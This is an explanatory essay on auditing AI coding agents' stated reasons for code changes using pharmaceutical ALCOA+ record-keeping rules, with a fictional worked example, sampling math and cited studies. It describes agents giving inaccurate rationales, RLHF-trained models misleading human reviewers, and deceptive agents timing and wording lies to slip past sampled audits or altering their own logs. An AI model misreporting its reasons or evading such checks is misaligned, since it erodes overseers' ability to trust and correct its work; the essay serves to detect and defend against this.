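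The 2011 Annex 11 says firms should document the reason for changing or deleting GMP data. The new draft would have the system ask for the reason automatically whenever a user replaces an old value with a new one. Someone not involved in the work should then review the audit trail, normally before the batch goes on sale, and verifying the reason should be a "key element" of that review. Draft Chapter 4 also includes in its definition of "contemporaneous" the expectation that a record should attest to what influenced a decision at the time. That wording comes from guidance for inspectors, and adopting the draft would put it into the GMP guidelines themselves.

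Neither draft explains how a reviewer could verify what influenced a decision. The automatic prompt may even become less useful when agents fill it in. When a hurried analyst types "error" or "see above", the reviewer knows to ask questions. An agent can fill every box with a specific, well-written sentence even if it has no record of the reason, so the reviewer gets no such warning.

Draft Chapter 4 makes the firm accountable for the integrity of any record it produces or processes with AI.

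### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Human review works only if the reviewer can tell good output from bad. Most experiments suggest that a fluent explanation doesn't help much with this and can make reviewers worse at it.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered questions with help from a language model that was sometimes wrong. When the model explained its answers, people relied on them more, whether the answers were right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers if the response also gave sources or if the explanation contradicted itself. For a change rationale, the closest equivalent to a source is a link to the line in the session log where the test ran or the reason first appeared.

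*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared a model before and after training that rewarded it for human approval. People had 3 to 10 minutes to judge the model's work. The training made the model no better at the tasks, but it raised the rate at which people accepted wrong answers by 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and by 18 on programming problems. The trained model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the simple tests people were likely to try. The people checking the code were programmers, so this is the closest of these experiments to code review.

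Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024) had 80 people check factual claims with either a search engine or a language model's explanations. The two groups were about equally accurate. People with explanations were faster, but they tended to follow an explanation even when it was wrong. Showing them arguments for and against each claim reduced this tendency, but they still did no better than people with the search engine.

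*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), by Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, reports five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced blind acceptance of the AI's answers when they made checking an answer much easier than solving the maze. An earlier study by Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found that explanations raised acceptance whether or not the AI was right, but its tasks included law-school admission questions, where a written argument gives the reader no quick way to check the answer.

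A rationale such as "To keep the fix small" is persuasive but hard to check. "Changes 15 lines in one file, where the database fix would have changed about 200" gives the reviewer two numbers, the first of which is visible in the diff.

The order in which people see information also matters. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that force people to think before accepting an AI's suggestion, such as by having them decide for themselves first. These designs reduced over-reliance more than plain explanations did, but participants disliked the most effective ones. A code reviewer could similarly read the diff and note its apparent purpose before opening the agent's description. If the two differ, the reviewer can ask why, which the description alone would probably not have prompted them to do.

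A team can also test its reviewers directly. Drapeau proposes testing whether a reviewer can find specific known faults, such as an invented reference or an unsupported claim about causes, under realistic time pressure. A software team could plant 20 false rationales among a month's real ones. If a reviewer catches 12, the estimated detection rate is 60%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. Drapeau would apply the result only to that person, system version and task, so the team would have to repeat the test after a significant change to the model.

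### A fault that no single record showed

Even an excellent reviewer can miss an error that is visible only across many records. Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, describes such a case in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. A European drug company had built an AI tool to classify deviations, the departures from procedure that a plant must record and investigate. The tool read a description of the incident, asked the person reporting it a few questions, then proposed a risk level and text for the corrective action. Each proposal looked reasonable, and the quality team approved them all.

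During a periodic review, Bhandari and the client compared the classifications by site and found that one site's deviations were always rated medium or low, though some should have been high risk. The tool was trained on data from a plant that made sterile products, while this site did packaging. It gave low scores to deviations that lacked words from its training data, such as "sterile".

Suppose one deviation in five across the company should be rated high. A reviewer who sees a single "medium" has no reason to suspect a fault, because most deviations are medium or low. But if the site's deviations were typical, the chance of 30 in a row with no high rating would be 0.8^30, or about 1 in 800. The approvals contained the evidence of the fault, but no reviewer looked at them all together.

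The client now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it wasn't trained on. Bhandari's account is one consultant's anecdote without published data, but the mechanism is ordinary. Sampling rationales across a project can expose the same kind of pattern, such as an agent that gives "keeps the fix small" as the reason for changes of every size.

### What a signature establishes

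A reviewer approves a change by signing it. Draft Chapter 4 describes a signature as the legally binding will of the signer. Under that draft, the signature's meaning should be clear, for example authorship, review or approval, and the signer should be qualified for that role. Under draft Annex 11, users would have to prove their identity again before signing electronically, and the system would show their name, the time and the meaning of the signature. The signature would stay permanently linked to the record, and a record changed after signing would show as unsigned.

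The approval button on a code-hosting site records a name and a time but says little about what the person checked. One reviewer may have read every line of the diff, and another may have glanced at the description and seen that the tests had passed. A team could ask reviewers to choose a more exact statement:

| Statement | What the reviewer needs to have done | Can the reviewer honestly sign it? |
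|---|---|---|
| "The description matches the change" | Compared the description with the diff and the log | Yes |
| "The stated reason would justify this change" | Judged the reason and the evidence for it | Yes, if qualified in the subject |
| "This is why the agent made the change" | Run experiments on the agent | Not from reading alone |

Approval normally covers at most the first two statements, so a signed rationale is normally no better evidence of the agent's motive than an unsigned one. Later readers may still assume that approval covers the third statement, especially if the project's history shows the reason under a respected colleague's name.

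A signature establishes who answers for the decision. Drapeau argues that a person and a model can divide the work but not the accountability, since only the person can sign. Accountability gives the reviewer a motive to check, but a signature doesn't prove that they did. Timestamps sometimes suggest that they didn't. If a 600-word description takes two and a half minutes to read and the approval came 40 seconds after the request opened, the reviewer can't have read it all.

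Code-hosting sites also lack the permanent link that the European drafters want. A team can set GitHub to withdraw an approval when somebody pushes new code, but editing the pull request's description leaves the approval in place. An agent or its user could therefore replace the stated reason after a reviewer had accepted it. The team's software can prevent this by storing a hash of the description at approval and blocking the merge if the text has changed since.

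## A worked example: one AI-made change recorded and audited

The company, the agent and every figure in this example are fictional. The company trains a small language model on customer-service messages. It starts with 6 million messages and runs a filter to remove duplicates, because repeated text wastes training time and makes the model more likely to memorise it. The filter treats two messages as duplicates if they share at least 80% of their five-word sequences, so it removes near-copies as well as exact ones. This takes a lot of comparisons, and last night the job ran for 6 hours 10 minutes in a 4-hour slot.

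On Tuesday an engineer, Marta, asks an agent to get the data ready for Friday's training run. The agent replaces the filter with one that removes only exact copies, and writes this message:

"This change replaces near-copy matching with exact matching because the job took 6 h 10 min and its slot is 4 h. The full run now takes 35 min and keeps 5.2 million messages, up from 4.8 million. The job was still too slow with more workers, and it ran out of memory with larger batches."

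Her colleague Joel approves the change that afternoon.

### A good record of the change

The company runs an open-weight model on its own machines, so it can keep the full reasoning trace and use the same version again later.

| Attribute | What the record holds | Who or what produces it | How an auditor checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributable | The agent's own account, model version, system prompt and session identifier, with Marta as owner and Joel as reviewer | The software around the agent, and the code-hosting site | Confirm from login records that Marta started the session |
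| Legible | A short message in plain words, with a link from each claim to the log | The agent writes the words and the software adds the links | Ask an engineer from another team to explain the change from the message |
| Contemporaneous | A sealed note of the reason before each edit, the last at 10:31 | The agent writes the notes and a timestamping authority dates them | Verify the timestamps and look for edits that came before their notes |
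| Original | The full session log, including the trace where the reason first appears | The software around the agent | Recompute the log's hash and compare it with the one in the commit message |
| Accurate | The claims in the message, and a copy of every file the agent could read | The agent makes the claims and the software copies the files | Compare the claims with other systems' logs, then re-run the task to test the reason |
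| Complete | All four runs of the job, including the two abandoned attempts | The computing cluster | Count the runs in the cluster's usage records |
| Consistent | The same figures in the notes, commit message and pull request | The agent, using a fixed template | Compare the three texts |
| Enduring | A locked copy of the log, kept until a year after the company retires the model | The archive | Try to delete a test record from an ordinary account |
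| Available | An index that leads from each commit to its log | The archive | Ask for this log and one from last year, and see how long they take to arrive |

The agent writes very little of this itself. *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation* (2026) describes a similar division of work for agents that tune training scripts. The agent proposes one change per trial, and separate software writes one permanent record of each trial, whatever the outcome. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes a pilot on coating X-ray mirrors in which an agent logged its work in an electronic laboratory notebook under its own account. People attached the measurements used to score it, so the agent couldn't choose or alter them.

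### A poor record of the same change

Suppose instead that the agent works under Marta's account and saves the change with the message "update filter". When she closes the coding tool, it deletes the session log. The following Tuesday she notices the bare message and asks a second model to write a better one from the diff. She replaces the original with the model's version, "Simplifies duplicate matching to improve performance". The commit keeps its old author date, so the history makes it look as if Marta wrote the explanation on the day of the change.

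Six attributes fail:

- **Attributable:** Marta's name is on one model's guess about another model's work, and the record names neither model.
- **Contemporaneous:** the message is a week late, and the author date hides that.
- **Original:** the new message has replaced the first one.
- **Complete:** the abandoned attempts are missing, and so is the fact that 400,000 more messages now stay in the data.
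- **Enduring and available:** the log no longer exists, so Marta has nothing to show an auditor.

The message is legible and consistently formatted, which makes it look better than most. It may be accurate about the change, since exact matching is simpler and faster. But an auditor can't test the reason, because the log was the only record of what the agent had read. Marta could have fixed the first two faults by labelling the message with its real author and date, but the log would still be gone.

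### Auditing the good record

An auditor who reads the file first may check whatever it happens to prove. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proposes fixing four things beforehand: the policy, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle the claim and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. The verdict is then "supported", "contradicted" or, if a necessary record is missing, "undecidable". Here the auditor writes down three claims: that the agent recorded its reason before it changed the filter, that the message matches what happened, and that the agent changed the filter because the job was slow.

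**Times.** The first claim holds. The last sealed note has a timestamp of 10:31, and the session log shows the first edit to the filter at 10:34. The cluster, which keeps its own clock, started the first run with the new filter at 10:36. The hosting site received the commit at 11:26.

**Checking claims against logs.** The company's job scheduler, which the agent can't write to, shows that last night's run took 6 hours 10 minutes, the new run took 35 minutes, and the slot is 4 hours. The job's own output shows 4.8 million messages before the change and 5.2 million after it.

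**Omitted attempts.** An agent's log can't show an action it didn't record, so the auditor needs a second record. Zhao illustrates this with a constructed case in which a firm states that a person approves every external email. For one email, the agent's log has a confirmation from its chat window, but the server that issues approvals has no approval for it. In the filter example, the cluster's usage records and the session log list the same four runs. The message mentions both attempts the agent abandoned, so the second claim holds too.

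The company could automate these comparisons, but a person should still check a sample of the results. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), a paper on AI research assistants, reports one test in which agents auditing another agent's work found inflated accuracy scores in only 7 of 9 cases.

To check the recorded reason for the change, the auditor restores the project as it was on Tuesday morning and gives the agent the same task 20 times. The agent switches to exact matching in 18 of the runs. The auditor then removes the slowness by editing the scheduler's records to show that the previous night's job took only 35 minutes, and repeats the task another 20 times. The agent still makes the switch in 17.

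Something else must have been driving the choice. The session log shows that at 09:41 the agent opened a planning file containing the line "Friday's run needs at least 5 million messages". The old filter left 4.8 million. The auditor deletes that line and runs two more sets:

| | Job appears slow | Job appears fast |
|---|---|---|
| Planning file asks for 5 million messages | 18 of 20 switch | 17 of 20 switch |
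| Line deleted | 4 of 20 switch | 2 of 20 switch |

The auditor needs all four sets because either cause might have been enough alone. If slowness alone were enough, the agent would have switched in most of the slow runs without the line, but it did so in only 4. With 20 runs per set, slowness could still raise the rate by 20 percentage points or so. The experiment measures how the agent tends to behave in this situation, which is strong evidence about Tuesday's run but can't prove what happened in it.

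Every attribute passes except accuracy, which fails only on the causal claim in the word "because". The job was slow, exact matching fixed it, and Joel could reasonably have approved the change for those reasons. Only speed appears in the trace, and the agent may have had no better access than Joel to what really influenced the change. *Correct Is Not Governed* (2026) describes a related problem in office work, where an agent can take the expected action while relying on a draft or an expired waiver.

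If Marta believes the false reason, she may rent a faster machine and put the old filter back. The next agent to read the planning file will probably loosen the filter again, or keep more spam, to reach the 5 million messages the file asks for. The auditor should leave the original message in place and add a dated correction, and Marta should change the file to ask for 5 million *distinct* messages.

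*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information on an agent's decisions. The company's software could log that the agent opened the planning file, but measuring the file's influence took 80 runs. The good record made those runs possible by preserving what the agent had read.

### How many records to audit

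No company will do all this for every change, so it has to take a sample. Suppose a share *p* of its rationales are bad. A randomly chosen one is good with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* of them are all good with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad rationale, that has to fall to 0.05, which gives:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

Gong and colleagues flagged 1.7% of pull request descriptions. If the same share of rationales is bad, the sample size *n* is about 175. If the auditor's check catches only 55% of the bad ones, as theirs did, the rate of detectable bad rationales is 0.017 × 0.55, or 0.94%, and *n* grows to about 320.

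| Share of rationales that are bad | Sample if the check catches all of them | Sample if it catches 55% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 108 |
| 1.7% | 175 | 319 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 1,088 |

These figures apply to descriptions that don't match the code. Nobody knows how often agents give false reasons, so an auditor looking for false reasons has to assume a rate.

If an auditor finds no bad rationales in a sample of 175, and the check is perfect, the auditor can claim that fewer than about 1.7% of all the rationales are bad, but not that none are. If the sample contains one bad rationale, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01% to about 3%. Estimating a rate near 1.7% to within one percentage point takes about 640 records. Small projects need smaller samples because each record the auditor reads is a noticeable part of the whole. If 7 of a project's 400 rationales are bad, a sample of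 about 140 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Auditors can also focus on the types of change where errors are more common. Gong and colleagues flagged 4.0% of descriptions for chores (routine maintenance) and 1.0% of those for tests or documentation. At those rates, an auditor would need to read 74 chore descriptions or 299 test descriptions to have the same chance of finding a bad one.

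Random sampling suits careless errors because an agent makes them whether or not anyone will check. The formula fails for deliberate deception in two ways. A deceptive agent may lie only once, where it matters most, and a sample of 175 from 10,000 records has less than a 2% chance of including that lie. It may also word the lie to get past the check. If the check catches 5% of such lies instead of 55%, the sample needed to detect a 1.7% rate rises from about 320 records to about 3,500.

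Choosing records by what each change could do works better against deception. The company might examine every change to its data filters, tests, logging and permissions, plus a random sample of the rest. Somebody other than the agent should draw that sample after the records are sealed, so that the agent can't know which ones will be checked.

### Whether the rules work without fear of punishment

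The main objection to using ALCOA+ for agents is that it was designed for people who have something to lose. Tentamus could suspend the supervisor who backdated records, but an agent has no job or reputation to protect. Kainan and Hershman (2026) write in *Agentic process evidence* that "you can't hold an ephemeral process accountable". If the rules work by making people afraid to lie, they will have little effect on agents.

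But many of the rules don't rely on fear. The FDA wants systems that make errors and omissions easy to detect. A page torn from a numbered notebook leaves a gap, whether or not the person who tore it out was afraid. In the filter example, the scheduler's records would have exposed a false running time no matter who or what wrote it. Detection also catches honest mistakes, which threats do little to prevent.

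Penalties can still have an effect. Marta owns the change and Joel approved it, so both have reasons to check the next one more carefully. *Agentic AI Systems in Electrical Power Systems Engineering* (2025), a review, lists escalating penalties for agents that repeatedly break rules, such as reduced privileges and closer monitoring. These can work even if the agent doesn't fear them, because it can't weaken the filter without permission to edit it.

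I think the reply succeeds for times, test results and missing attempts, which are easy to check. It is weaker for the reasons given for a change. Fear of being caught may keep an analyst honest about a motive even when nobody could check it, but a company can't count on that from an agent. Training models to be honest might replace some of this deterrence, unless it just teaches them to satisfy a checker.

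### What others have tried

Several recent papers propose such records for AI in medicine. *Potential Role of Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Toxicologic Pathology* (2026) came out of a roundtable on the study of tissue damage from drugs, whose participants worried about AI tools that invent references. It suggests designing agents around ALCOA++ to help gain regulators' acceptance. *Large language models in healthcare quality management*, a review, applies ALCOA+ to records that language models generate when people consent to clinical trials. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) works through a GMP case in which an agent flags a six-minute pressure drop on a sterile filling line. Today the evidence would be spread over four systems, but the protocol would link it in one chain for an inspector who might arrive six months later.

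In the closest published trial, *Agile V* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026), agents wrote about 500 lines of software for testing electronic hardware. Koch and Wellbrock say their framework supports ALCOA+. One agent wrote the code, another wrote tests without seeing the code, and a "Compliance Auditor" agent recorded the reasons for design choices. Koch and Wellbrock ran the study themselves, without an outside auditor, and judged the records by whether each type of document was present and complete. They didn't test whether the recorded reasons were the real ones. The framework keeps agents in its checking phase from inheriting the coding agent's context. This makes the tests more independent, but if the rule covers the Compliance Auditor, that agent may be explaining choices it never saw.

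Idaho National Laboratory tried something similar under nuclear quality rules. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (Bhave, Simon and colleagues, 2026) describes using agents to add two test cases to a program that simulates tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used in fusion. The project's rules required developers to disclose AI use in each commit, save the session logs and have a person review the work. The agents' readable summaries of those logs "abbreviated or obscured" how they made decisions. In long sessions the agents also overlooked written instructions, so the researchers recommend a script that adds the log to each commit automatically.

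Kainan and Hershman propose a signed statement that links agent sessions to the commit they produced. The statement must name an accountable person, but the field for intent is optional. They haven't reported using the system in practice.

*K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a working research assistant that keeps two records. The agent writes its hypotheses and decisions in a notebook where it can add entries but not erase them. Separate software logs each of the agent's actions, with a fingerprint of every file it touches. The agent has no tool for writing to that log, but it can run commands with the user's permissions, so it could presumably still alter the log. The log doesn't yet capture software versions, which an auditor would need to re-run the work. The team's employer makes the assistant and sells a related product, and the team's evaluation scored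 the assistant's results rather than these records.

The log labels each link between an action and a file as "observed", "inferred" or "declared", and a link supported only by the model's own statement stays "declared" permanently. A team could usefully apply the "declared" label to every stated reason for a change until somebody tests it.
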